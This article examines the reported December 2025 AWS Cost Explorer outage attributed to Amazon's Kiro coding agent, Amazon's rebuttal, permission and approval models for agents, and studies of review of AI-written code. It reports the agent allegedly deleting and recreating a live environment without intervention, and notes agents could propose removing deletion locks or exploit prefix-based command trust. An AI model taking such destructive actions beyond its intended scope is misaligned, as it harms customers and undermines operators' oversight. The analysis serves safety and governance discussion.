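# The Kiro AWS outage in arguments about human review of autonomous coding agents

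## Coding agents, permissions and code review

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused a 13-hour outage in December 2025 of one service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business. Amazon blamed a misconfigured access role, meaning that someone's permissions were set wrongly. People argued over who or what is responsible when an agent's action goes wrong, and over whether people can supervise such agents by reviewing their work. GeekWire highlighted the first question at the time in *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*.

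### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code and also runs commands or changes systems on a person's behalf. It combines a language model, which takes in and produces text, with a harness, an ordinary program that can open files, run commands and call other services. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a "tool call", such as listing the files in a folder. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

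Amazon describes the same loop in its documentation for Kiro, with an added step. Before the harness carries out a tool call, it checks the call against a list of rules, which can block the call, require the user's approval or allow it to run.

A tool that only suggests code has no such loop. It offers the next few lines, and nothing happens until a programmer accepts them and runs the program. Bolin points out that an agent's output includes the changes it makes to the machine as well as its closing message. A programmer loses only the time it takes to reject a bad suggestion, but an agent may have run a bad command and deleted something before anyone reads that message.

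What a command can affect depends on where the harness runs. The desktop and command-line versions of Kiro run on the engineer's own computer and use the engineer's credentials, the stored keys that prove the engineer's identity to other systems. The web and mobile versions, still in preview in August 2026, run in an isolated cloud environment and submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that isn't applied until someone accepts it.

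### Kiro and Amazon Q Developer

Amazon released a preview of Kiro on 14 July 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Kiro* (2025). Kiro is an integrated development environment, an editor in which programmers write, run and test code. Amazon's engineers use it, and the company sells it to customers.

Marc Brooker, a senior AWS engineer, explained the reasoning behind it in Software Engineering Radio's *Marc Brooker on Spec-Driven AI Dev* (2026). Developers had moved from using AI as autocomplete to "vibe coding", building software by typing one request after another. Amazon's teams found that this worked well for a first prototype but badly for a large existing code base. The model would add the feature they asked for but break something that had worked before, because it had lost track of earlier requirements.

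Amazon's remedy was specification-driven development, in which the developer and the agent first write down what the program should do. *Introducing Kiro*, the launch post by Swaminathan and Singh, uses an online craft shop as its example. The developer types "Add a review system for products", and Kiro drafts requirements for viewing, creating, filtering and rating reviews, including edge cases. Once the developer approves those, Kiro drafts a technical design. It then breaks the design into ordered tasks, each linked to a requirement. The developer can start the tasks one at a time and inspect the resulting code. Developers can also set up "hooks", which are jobs that run automatically on an event such as saving a file. One example scans for leaked credentials before a developer commits code.

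The specification also supplies tests. Brooker's example in Software Engineering Radio is a driver, which is software that programs use to connect to a database. Its specification requires every connection attempt to carry an authorisation token, and an automated test tries a very large number of ways of using the driver to look for an attempt without one. Brooker expects that for many code bases people will stop reading most generated code, much as programmers stopped reading compilers' machine-level output, and will review the specification and tests instead. Brooker values code review for improving design but is "not super optimistic" about it as a way to prevent bugs. Brooker's employer sells the tool, and Brooker knew of no side-by-side comparison between the two ways of working. Reviewing a specification also would not limit the commands an agent runs while it works, because a specification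 describes only the finished program.

Kiro's predecessor was Amazon Q Developer, an assistant that worked as a plug-in for existing editors and offered code generation, debugging help and chat. Q Developer also had an agent that could plan and make changes across several files, according to Real Python's *Amazon Q Developer*, and Amazon turned Q's command-line tool into Kiro's. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement* (2026) makes the two products sound more different than they are when it contrasts Kiro's structured specifications with a tool that reacts to individual prompts. AWS stopped taking new Q Developer sign-ups on 15 May 2026 and will end support for the plug-ins on 30 April 2027, so both products were in service in December 2025.

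### Three different approvals

Arguments about agents often use "review" or "approval" for three checks that involve different people and catch different mistakes.

The authorisation prompt goes to the agent's own operator, the person who gave it the task. In an early version of Kiro, the operator saw each proposed command and could edit it, reject it, run it once, or run it and trust similar commands from then on. The last option reduced the number of later prompts. According to Kiro's *Privacy and security*, last updated in August 2026, an operator could trust every command that began with a given word, or use a single asterisk to trust all commands. Kiro compared only the opening characters, so it would also accept an unrelated command added to the end of a trusted one. By November 2026, according to Kiro's *Permissions*, Amazon had changed the software to split such chains and check each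 part.

A separate setting controls file edits. In Autopilot, the default mode, Kiro applies edits immediately and the operator can undo them afterwards. In Supervised mode, it pauses after each round of edits so that the operator can accept or reject them. The agent has the same technical abilities in both modes.

Amazon warns users about the risk of switching the prompts off. In Kiro's *Security considerations*, it says that a request to "optimize my EC2 instances" (virtual servers that customers rent from AWS) might shut down running instances. It tells users never to trust all tools in production (the live systems that customers use) and holds users responsible for everything Kiro does. These documents date from mid-2026 or later, so they cannot show which prompts an Amazon engineer saw in December 2025.

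In peer review, a second person reads a proposed code change before it joins the main version of the program. AWS (2021), in comments to the US standards agency NIST, reproduced a June 2020 article by the engineer Clare Liguori on how this works at Amazon. A member of the team that owns the service must approve every change, and the pipeline, the automated system that builds and releases software, blocks any change that lacks approval. The reviewer considers whether the code is correct and has enough tests, whether existing alarms would catch a failure, and whether the team could reverse the change after release. Liguori calls the step critical because it is the last manual one. The pipeline then runs tests, installs the change on a series of test copies of the service and releases it, usually with nobody watching. Changes to settings and infrastructure go through the same process, since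 a bad setting can do as much harm as bad code.

Approval in production concerns an action on the live system, whether or not it involves new code. AWS states in *Operator access* that its staff work through interfaces that issue short-lived credentials and require more than one person to approve sensitive operations, though someone must still decide which operations count as sensitive. Google describes a similar arrangement in Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services*, where an employee who wants access must give a justification and find an approver. The approver judges whether this person should do this thing to this system now, rather than whether some code is well written. In a chapter on engineering culture, Google lists access reviews and code reviews as separate items. One safeguard that Amazon introduced after the outage was "mandatory peer review for production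 access", which is an approval of access but could be mistaken for code review.

### One small change

For example, a team might run a service that resizes photographs for a website. Large files fail because the service times out after five seconds, so an engineer asks an agent to raise the limit to ten. The agent edits one line in a settings file, then shows an authorisation prompt with the command that would run the tests. The engineer approves it by clicking Run. So far, nothing has changed outside the engineer's computer.

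The engineer submits the edit for peer review. A colleague notices that another program, which waits for the finished pictures, times out after eight seconds, so a ten-second limit would only move the failure to that program. They agree on seven seconds. The colleague approves the change, and the pipeline tests and releases it. Nobody has logged in to a live server, and most changes need no further steps.

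This time, though, three live servers keep the old setting, and someone has to restart them by hand. The engineer requests access to do this. A second person reads the request, sees that restarting all three together would stop uploads across the site, and approves it on the condition that the servers are restarted one at a time. The access expires an hour later.

If an agent with the engineer's permissions on the live system is given only the original complaint, "Large photos are failing, fix it," the model may return a command that changes the setting directly on the live servers, or one that restarts them all. AWS receives a call with the engineer's credentials and carries it out if the engineer's role allows it. The colleague has no proposed edit to read, and the pipeline can't test the setting first or reverse it automatically. A second person is involved only if the system also requires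 one when the engineer acts directly, and it doesn't require one for an engineer with standing access to production.

The authorisation prompt is then the only remaining check. The person who answers it also set the task, presumably wants it finished, and may have configured the software weeks ago to trust commands of this kind. An engineer who typed the same command by hand could skip the same checks, but would at least have chosen the command.

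### Least privilege and the human in the loop

The standard defence against this is least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access its task needs. AWS recommended it to NIST for both people and software, and advised organisations to check continually for access that had been granted but not used, and to remove it. It also recommended limiting people's direct access to live systems as far as possible, with a closely monitored, time-limited route for emergencies. Google has pursued the same idea, partly to reduce outages, under the name Zero Touch, in which staff reach production only through tools that make predictable changes.

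A common method is temporary elevated access. AWS's *Temporary elevated access for Amazon Web Services accounts* defines this as a process in which a person requests a permission for one task and a set period, someone approves the request, and the system tracks how the permission is used. The restart in the photograph example worked this way.

Coding agents are hard to reconcile with least privilege because they tend to inherit a person's access. A senior engineer's role has to cover everything the engineer might do in a year, while the agent's task may need only a small part of that access. Amazon warns in its security guidance for Kiro that the agent may be able to use any AWS credentials stored on the machine. It advises users to supply temporary credentials, set up a separate profile for the agent and remove credentials they do not need. An engineer who skips these steps leaves the agent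 with the full role.

Operators can loosen many of the rules in Kiro's own software for convenience, but AWS enforces an access role on its side, whichever program sends the command. The role therefore sets the maximum blast radius, which is how much of a system and how many of its users one faulty change can affect. It doesn't prevent mistakes within that limit, so an agent that needs permission to restart servers can still restart the wrong ones.

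Having a human in the loop means that a person must approve a machine's action before it takes effect, and people hope that this person will exercise judgement. All three checks can fit this definition, so a claim that an agent had a human in the loop means little unless we know who approved which action. The definition also doesn't require that person to understand what they approved.

In Kiro's Supervised mode, the operator reviews every edit, but only after Kiro has written it to disk. Rejecting an edit restores the old files. The timing hardly matters for a file on one engineer's laptop, because the edit can be fully undone. A command sent to a live system may be impossible to reverse, so it needs approval before it runs. By November 2026 Kiro also offered a mode named "Approve for me", in which a model evaluates the actions that no rule settles. It approves those it rates as safe, blocks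 those it rates as unsafe and refers the doubtful ones to the operator, so there is no human in the loop for the actions it approves.

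## The December 2025 outage and the dispute over its cause

### The February report

On 20 February 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that a system used by AWS customers had been interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, a long summary of the article, engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" as the remedy. An environment is the collection of servers, databases and settings on which a program runs.

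Nobody has published the commands that Kiro ran or the request that the engineer typed. The request would show whether the engineer chose the deletion by asking Kiro to rebuild the environment, or whether the model chose it when asked to fix a fault. The newspaper's sources favoured the second version. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

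The sources also said Kiro could do so much damage because Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineer also did not need a second person's approval before making changes, although Amazon would normally require it. Several employees described another incident in recent months, involving Amazon Q Developer, that also lacked a second approval. Staff expressed several doubts in the article, and the senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

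The newspaper printed Amazon's defence alongside these claims. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon blamed "user error, not AI error" and said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The company called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

### Amazon's rebuttal

Later on 20 February, Amazon published a post titled "Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI". GeekWire observed that the post largely restated, more pointedly, the defence already in the article.

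Amazon wrote in the post that the disruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS. It said the disruption was limited to one of its 39 regions, each a group of data centres in one part of the world, and that computing, storage, databases and AI services kept working. The newspaper's source had called the outages small, so the two accounts do not conflict on scale.

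Amazon, however, described the location of the outage in two ways. A spokesperson told reporters, including TechRadar's (*Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*), that the service had failed in "one of our two Regions in Mainland China". Amazon's post said one region of 39 and didn't mention China. Corey Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills and writes a newsletter about AWS, objected in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) that the accurate description was "Cost Explorer for an entire partition". A partition is a set of regions that AWS keeps separate from the rest, with separate customer accounts, and the two mainland regions form one. Amazon and Quinn could both be right if Amazon runs Cost Explorer for all of mainland China from a single region, in which case every AWS customer there lost the tool.

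Amazon also said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption, which is plausible for a tool that many people open only to check a bill. The lack of inquiries is evidence about how much harm the outage did, but not about what caused it.

The length of the outage is less clear. The newspaper's figure of 13 hours remains the only estimate. Amazon called the interruption "brief" and gave no figure. Few people who run online services would call 13 hours brief, but Amazon did not dispute the number in a post written to correct the newspaper.

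Amazon blamed the outage on a misconfigured role, a problem it said could occur with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". It did not mention a deletion. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment.

According to both accounts, an engineer was using Kiro in December, Cost Explorer failed in mainland China, and a role had wider permissions than it should have had. Both also say that Amazon added safeguards afterwards, including mandatory peer review for production access and, according to the Financial Times, staff training. Amazon did not say what Kiro did, what the engineer had asked for, whether anyone saw an authorisation prompt or who had set up the role. It mentioned "numerous safeguards" but named only peer review, and it did not say whether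 it had changed anything in Kiro.

### The second incident

Amazon called the Financial Times's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but its earlier statements had been less categorical. The blogger rysiek (2026), in *Entirely Foreseeable AWS Outages*, quotes Amazon as telling the newspaper that "in both instances, this was user error, not AI error". The newspaper also reported Amazon as saying that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". AWS's statement to The Decoder and TechRadar described safeguards introduced "following these events".

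An AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire, in an update to its story, that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, outside AWS. This removes most of the contradiction, because Amazon accepts that there was a second event. The senior AWS employee's remark that "we've already seen at least two production outages" fits this version only if "we" meant Amazon as a whole.

Press accounts of the second incident differ on its date and the tool involved. A Reuters story in The Standard places both outages in December, while The Decoder says only that the second came in recent months. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* attributes both to Kiro, while The Decoder attributes one to Amazon Q Developer. Nobody has said publicly which system failed, for how long, or what the agent did to it, so anyone who cites the incident as proof of a pattern is relying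 on little more than the fact that it happened.

### The unpublished postmortem

According to the Financial Times, Amazon posted an internal postmortem, a written analysis of the failure, which described an outage of AWS cost management features. The document could settle much of the dispute, but TechRadar notes that Amazon never shared it publicly. Amazon wrote in its rebuttal that its teams review every such incident together, whatever the effect on customers, through a process called Correction of Error.

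Keeping the postmortem internal is consistent with AWS's normal policy. AWS promises a public summary only when an issue has "broad and significant customer impact", such as when a significant share of a service's infrastructure fails. The latest listed summary covers an outage in October 2025. A failure of Cost Explorer in one region would not clearly qualify. But Amazon chose to dispute the cause in public, and readers have to take both its explanation and the newspaper's unnamed sources on trust.

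Later references add almost nothing to these two sources. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) dates the outage to 15 December, which its editors explain is a placeholder for "mid-December". They present Kiro's role as an allegation and record Amazon's denial, though an automated classification on the same page lists AI as the main cause. Most of the reports attached to the entry are news stories about the Financial Times article or Amazon's reply to it, so the entry does not independently confirm that Kiro caused the outage.

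### Which controls would have stopped it?

If the newspaper's sources are right, the outage required both a role that permitted the deletion and a command to delete, although Amazon's phrase "user error, not AI error" implies a single cause. Removing either the permission or the command would have prevented the outage. Several controls could have done this, and they differ in how much they depend on the judgement of the person or model at work.

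Amazon stressed that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action, and CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* took this to mean that the AI "did not bypass human engineers". But operators could turn the prompts off, and Amazon has not said whether this engineer had done so. The words "without intervention" suggest either that the prompts were off or that the engineer approved them without much thought.

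A prompt would have helped only if the engineer had recognised the danger, and Quinn's account suggests that was unlikely. In a column for The Register, quoted in LowEndBox's *The New Reality*, he pieced together the events from Reddit posts, comments on the incident and Amazon's own post. He wrote that Kiro started a "teardown-and-replace" in CloudFormation, the AWS service that builds a set of cloud resources from a written template, while the engineer was in a production environment by mistake. This account is Quinn's alone, and Reddit posts are weak evidence. If he is right, the engineer would have read the prompt as a routine request to rebuild a test copy and would probably have clicked Run. A prompt that prominently named the live environment might have worked better.

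A second approver would have had a better chance of noticing the problem, since a colleague who saw a plan to delete the live Cost Explorer environment would very likely have objected or at least asked why. Gizmodo writes that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, while The Decoder describes this as a rule for engineers. Kiro's own prompts go to a single operator, so the two-person rule was presumably part of Amazon's internal procedures.

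Amazon's new safeguard requires peer review for production access, which does not guarantee that a colleague sees such a plan. If the engineer had asked for access to fix a fault in Cost Explorer, a colleague might reasonably have approved the request before Kiro had proposed anything, and Kiro could then have used the access to delete the environment. The review would have prevented the deletion only if the approver had limited what the access allowed or had asked to see each destructive command. If Quinn's account is correct, the review would have offered one other protection, because the engineer would have learned from having to request access that the environment was production.

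A narrower role, without permission to delete the environment, would have prevented the outage. AWS itself enforces the role, so it would have blocked the deletion regardless of what the model proposed or the engineer clicked. Amazon's explanation that the engineer's permissions were broader than expected depends on the expected permissions being narrow enough to make the command fail. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare company Veradigm, went further in TechTarget, saying that engineers should generally be unable to run commands in production, with or without AI.

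Amazon has not described the role it expected the engineer to have, so it is hard to judge fully whether that role would have prevented the deletion. Someone who maintains Cost Explorer's infrastructure may sometimes need to replace parts of it, and a role that allows this work might also have allowed the deletion.

Neither Amazon nor the newspaper's sources mentioned protection against deletion. Cloud providers, including AWS, let teams lock certain resources so that commands to delete them fail until someone removes the lock. If the environment had been locked, Kiro would have received an error message. But an agent's harness passes errors back to the model, which could then have proposed removing the lock. A lock reliably stops an agent from deleting a resource only if the agent's role lacks permission to remove the lock.

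The role and the lock would both have worked without anyone judging Kiro's plan correctly, so Amazon has good grounds for treating access control as the main thing to fix. Its use of the word "user" is harder to defend, because in a large company the person who uses a role is often not the person who defined it, and Amazon did not say who misconfigured this one. If the engineer did not know how far the permissions extended, they may have had good reason to expect AWS to block a dangerous command.

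The Decoder argues that adding safeguards afterwards "sits uneasily" with the claim of simple user error. This is only partly persuasive, because requiring a second approver is also a sensible response to human mistakes. The timing does show that Amazon had allowed at least one engineer to change a live system without a second person's approval, which was a weakness in its procedures however blame is divided between the engineer and Kiro.

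### Could a person have done the same?

Amazon is right that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. An engineer with that role could have typed the same commands, and AWS would have carried them out. Gizmodo concedes this but replies that no person made the error. People deciding how to use agents also need to know how likely an engineer and an agent each are to make it.

An engineer trying to repair a live service would probably have looked for a smaller fix before deleting it, because deletion takes the service down at once, rebuilding can be slow, and the engineer would have to explain the result to colleagues. A model relies on its prompt and its training, and it may have no indication that customers depend on the environment. rysiek acknowledges that recreating a production environment can be a valid strategy in specific circumstances, but the engineer in this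 case seems not to have intended or expected it.

rysiek also objects to the comparison with "any developer tool". Engineers already automate this work with programs such as Ansible and Puppet, which follow written instructions. These programs can have bugs, but they generally do the same thing each time, so a team can test them and fix what it finds. A language model can respond differently to the same prompt. A successful trial of an agent is therefore weaker evidence about what it will do next time.

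Amazon could answer that people are also unpredictable, and companies let them work on live systems under controls. It could also answer that, if Quinn's account of a mistaken environment is right, the deletion may have been a reasonable step in the wrong environment. An engineer who made the same mistake and started the same replacement by hand would have caused the same outage. The case against Kiro is much stronger if the information it had showed that the system was live, or if it could easily have checked.

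Amazon also told the Financial Times that it had not seen evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures. A fair comparison would require knowing how many production changes agents and people each made, how difficult those changes were, and how many caused outages. Amazon's statement and one or two incidents are not enough to establish whether agents are more error-prone than people.

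### The October 2025 outage

Several news stories mentioned the Cost Explorer failure alongside a much larger AWS outage two months earlier, which lasted about as long. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* dates the October outage from 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 to 2:20 pm the next day, or about 14 and a half hours. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), based on the company's own monitoring of internet services, puts it at over 15 hours.

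The December outage had much smaller consequences than the October one, so comparing them by duration alone makes the Kiro incident look far more serious than it was. The October outage began in Northern Virginia with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. It disrupted hundreds of companies, including Apple, McDonald's and Epic Games, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Cloud Reputation Takes Hit After Outage Lasting 15 Hours* (2025). In December, customers in mainland China could not use a tool for examining their spending, but their own websites and databases kept running.

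AWS traced the October failure to ordinary automation that maintains DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. One program regularly writes a plan showing which servers each name should point to, and three copies of a second program apply the plans independently. On 19 October one of these copies ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address for the region, another copy had applied a newer plan. The slow copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one, which the faster copy then deleted in a routine clean-up.

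The deletion removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the automation unable to repair the entry, so engineers had to fix it by hand. They restored the DNS information in under three hours, but by then the failure had spread to other systems. AWS could not launch new virtual servers normally until the following afternoon, and faulty health checks kept taking working equipment out of service.

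This supports part of Amazon's argument, since software without any AI deleted something vital while acting within its permissions. It also weakens rysiek's case for trusting conventional tools, because the flaw went unnoticed until an unlikely combination of delays exposed it. But AWS could then reconstruct the sequence of events, switch off the automation worldwide and start fixing the flaw. Finding and removing whatever leads a language model to propose a deletion is much harder, so the practical response is usually to restrict what the model's commands can affect.

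### Quinn's two criticisms

Quinn credits AWS with taking responsibility for its ordinary outages and handling them very well, and he cannot recall it ever demanding that a newspaper correct its coverage of one. It demanded a correction over Kiro within a day, and in March Amazon published a second rebuttal, about its retail site. Quinn concludes that Amazon chose to sacrifice "its own engineers' reputations" rather than admit that its AI tool might have played a part.

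Amazon had a commercial reason to protect the tool's reputation. GeekWire points out that stories about AI-caused outages are especially unwelcome to a company that sells AI agents. LowEndBox argues more generally that a company that has promoted AI as highly capable loses more by admitting a fault in it than by blaming an employee, because everyone already accepts that people make mistakes.

The access role was a real fault, and a motive does not make Amazon's explanation false. Quinn does not think AI coding tools are uniquely dangerous or that Amazon's outages are unusual, and he says he has not used Kiro at scale. He thinks a healthy engineering culture would accept that the tool contributed and explain what it was changing. Amazon explained what it was changing when it announced peer review, but it did not accept that the tool contributed. It could have done so without giving up its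 point about permissions.

Quinn also criticizes the remedy, because peer review takes people and he says Amazon has been laying them off "by the thousands". The company announced about 14,000 job cuts in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Those totals do not show how many of the people who left could have reviewed work on production systems, or whether the Cost Explorer team lost any such reviewers.

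Quinn describes the new rule as peer review of "AI-generated production changes", but Amazon announced peer review of access to production systems. Checking every change that an agent writes could take up a large part of a team's day. Approving an access request may take a few minutes, and the number of requests depends on how often engineers need to work on live systems directly. Amazon's version therefore requires less staff time, but the second person still has to be available when something breaks, possibly at night, and has to know the service well enough to recognise a dangerous request. A team that has lost its most experienced members may have nobody with that knowledge, even if someone is available to approve the request.

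## TechTarget's argument that AI-written code goes unreviewed

In an article for TechTarget the week after the February report, Beth Pariseau also considered whether companies have enough people to check agents' work. She treated the outage as one case of a wider habit, writing that AWS engineers were "far from alone in not always peer-reviewing AI-generated code". She supported this with a developer survey and comments from an engineer and two industry analysts, who had different concerns.

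The incident led Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at Veradigm, to question how much AWS's engineers can do to live systems. Middleton doubted that anyone, "AI or not", should have that much access without peer review.

James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, described a complaint from clients, though not from AWS specifically, about what they call "lazy engineering", in which developers under pressure to deliver faster give the AI too much latitude. The resulting code passes a unit test, which checks one small piece of a program in isolation, but causes problems when combined with the rest of the system. Andersen attributed some of this to people learning a new technology, and expected them to follow the usual peer reviews and testing plans in the meantime.

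Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester Research, said that "AI guardrails are suggestions rather than hard boundaries" and wanted traditional testing alongside AI-based testing. He also predicted that the volume of AI-written code may overwhelm testers, that they will turn to AI for help, and that there will be more outages in which "the AI broke it".

Cornwall's remark about guardrails is true of only some safeguards. A model may fail to follow an instruction in a prompt, such as "never touch production", but it cannot exceed the limits of an access role, because AWS itself enforces them. For the December outage, Cornwall's complaint is therefore a reason to rely on the role, which is close to Middleton's position.

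### The Sonar survey

The survey figures come from Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). Sonar (also called SonarSource) surveyed 1,149 developers online in October 2025, all of whom had used AI at work in the past year. Pariseau cites its findings that 96% of respondents don't trust AI code to be functionally correct and that only 48% always check it before committing it.

Both results come from a question that asked respondents how far they agreed with a series of statements, on a five-point scale. Only 4% completely agreed with the statement "I trust that AI code is functionally correct". The 96% is everyone else, including people who somewhat agreed and people who neither agreed nor disagreed. Sonar said that 96% "don't fully trust" the code. TechTarget dropped "fully", which makes mild reservations sound like distrust.

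The other statement was "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it". 48% completely agreed, 27% somewhat agreed and 3% completely disagreed. Someone who somewhat agrees with "always" probably means "usually", so the result does not show that half of developers leave AI code unchecked. In the same survey, 95% said they put at least some effort into reviewing, testing and correcting AI output. But people tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true share who always check could be below 48%.

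The bigger problem for Pariseau's argument is that checking code before committing it is not peer review. A commit records a set of changes in a project's history, usually on a separate branch where the developer can work without affecting anyone else. A colleague normally reviews the changes later, when the developer opens a pull request. Whether developers read AI code before committing it therefore doesn't show whether anyone else reviews it. The survey result does suggest that reviewers sometimes receive code that the person submitting it hasn't read, which makes their job harder.

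Sonar also has a commercial interest in these results. It sells SonarQube, a tool that scans code for faults, and calls it the "essential verification layer for AI code" in the last chapter of its report. In an online summary, Sonar says that SonarQube users are 44% less likely to have outages caused by AI-generated code. Companies that buy a scanning tool may be more careful in other ways too, so the comparison is weak evidence that the tool prevents outages.

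### Whether code review would have caught the December deletion

The December deletion was reportedly an unapproved action on a live system, so there may have been no pull request for a colleague to review. There is also no sign of a mistake in the code. The commands apparently worked as designed, but they were run on an environment that should have been left alone.

Code review could have helped if the change had gone through Amazon's pipeline. If Quinn is right that Kiro used CloudFormation, the change could have gone through the pipeline as an edit to a template. But the engineer's role evidently allowed the change to bypass the pipeline.

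Middleton's point about access therefore fits the outage better than Pariseau's point about unreviewed code. As long as engineers can change production directly, code review is effectively voluntary. If a company removes direct access, their changes have to go through the pipeline, where a colleague must approve them. The company then depends more on its reviewers, so Pariseau's concern matters more once the access problem is fixed.

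### Whether AI-written code gets less review

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written in public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. They found that 61% received no review, which at first seems to confirm Pariseau's claim.

But in projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' pull requests received no review, compared with 35% of the people's. AI tools did much of this reviewing, but the shares with at least one human reviewer were almost equal, at about 30% for agents' pull requests and 31% for people's. Some of the human involvement was shallow, though. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on people's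 pull requests.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a wider gap in the public code of AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects. The share of pull requests with a formal human review was typically about 8 percentage points lower among those that used AI. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines of changed code had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI, and to 46% for those that didn't. The large fall in both groups is more consistent with reviewers being short of time than with special carelessness about AI. Part of the fall could also reflect longer changes, which tend to attract fewer comments per line.

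Reviewers don't seem to trust AI code too readily. In a survey of 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most reported lower initial trust in AI-written pull requests, but they described much the same range of checks as for human-written ones.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* by tracking the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. Some passages were labelled as AI-generated, though people had written all of the code. Some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw the same passage without it, so the comparison isolates the label's effect.

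Participants spent longer looking at labelled code, and the difference grew with the code's complexity. They spent 15 seconds, or 60%, longer on one 25-line passage. But the distance their eyes jumped between resting points, which is longer when someone skims, did not change. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the eye tracker showed only that they had taken more time.

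Other studies also suggest that AI code takes longer to review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covers 278,790 review conversations, found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. In Sonar's survey, 38% of developers said AI code took more effort to review than a colleague's, and 27% said it took less. If this is right, doubling a team's output with AI would more than double the work of reviewing it.

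### A company that doubled its output

AWS itself warns on its security blog that "agents produce output faster than humans can review it". The most detailed evidence of the effects comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. It uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

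The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, and by then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level because more people were also contributing code, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total also grew, roughly nine times as many pull requests went without human review as before.

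Human review also became thinner. The share of pull requests that received a written review comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but silently approved twice as many. This suggests that reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of time for detailed criticism and that none of it went to the extra output, although they may have read the code carefully before silently approving it.

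Yet reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of pull requests. This is the best evidence against Pariseau's worry, because if reviewers had been letting through many more serious faults, developers should have had to undo more changes. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught the faults that people no longer did, or perhaps human review had never prevented many reverts.

Reverts are a crude measure, however, and He and colleagues say that reverts miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. Developers often repair a faulty change with another change rather than undoing it. Bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier level, while pull requests overall grew to 1.8 times. The researchers could not tell how many of these fixes were for old faults and how many were for new ones, but they found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change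 with a bug fix than with a new feature. An outage like the one in December might not appear in such data, because a command sent to a live system doesn't create a pull request that someone could revert.

Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites less reassuring figures from Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high use of AI. Incidents per pull request more than tripled, and pull requests merged without review rose by 31%. Faros is a vendor, and teams that adopt AI heavily may also change in other ways, so these figures deserve less weight than He and colleagues' study. But that study covers a single company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, and other companies may have fared worse.

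### Illustration: review hours when output doubles

Suppose each engineer on a team of ten submits five pull requests a week, and a colleague needs 30 minutes to review each one. The team spends 25 hours a week on review, or two and a half hours per engineer.

If AI doubles the number of pull requests, review takes 50 hours a week, or five hours per engineer. In He and colleagues' study, pull requests also grew from 35 lines to 61. If the same happens here and reading time grows in proportion, each review takes about 52 minutes and the total rises to 87 hours a week, more than a full working day per engineer.

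The team may be unwilling to spend more than the original 25 hours on review. It could then spend 15 minutes on each pull request, less than a third of the time needed, or review about 29 of the 100 properly and approve the rest without review. The second option is better if the team can tell which changes are risky.

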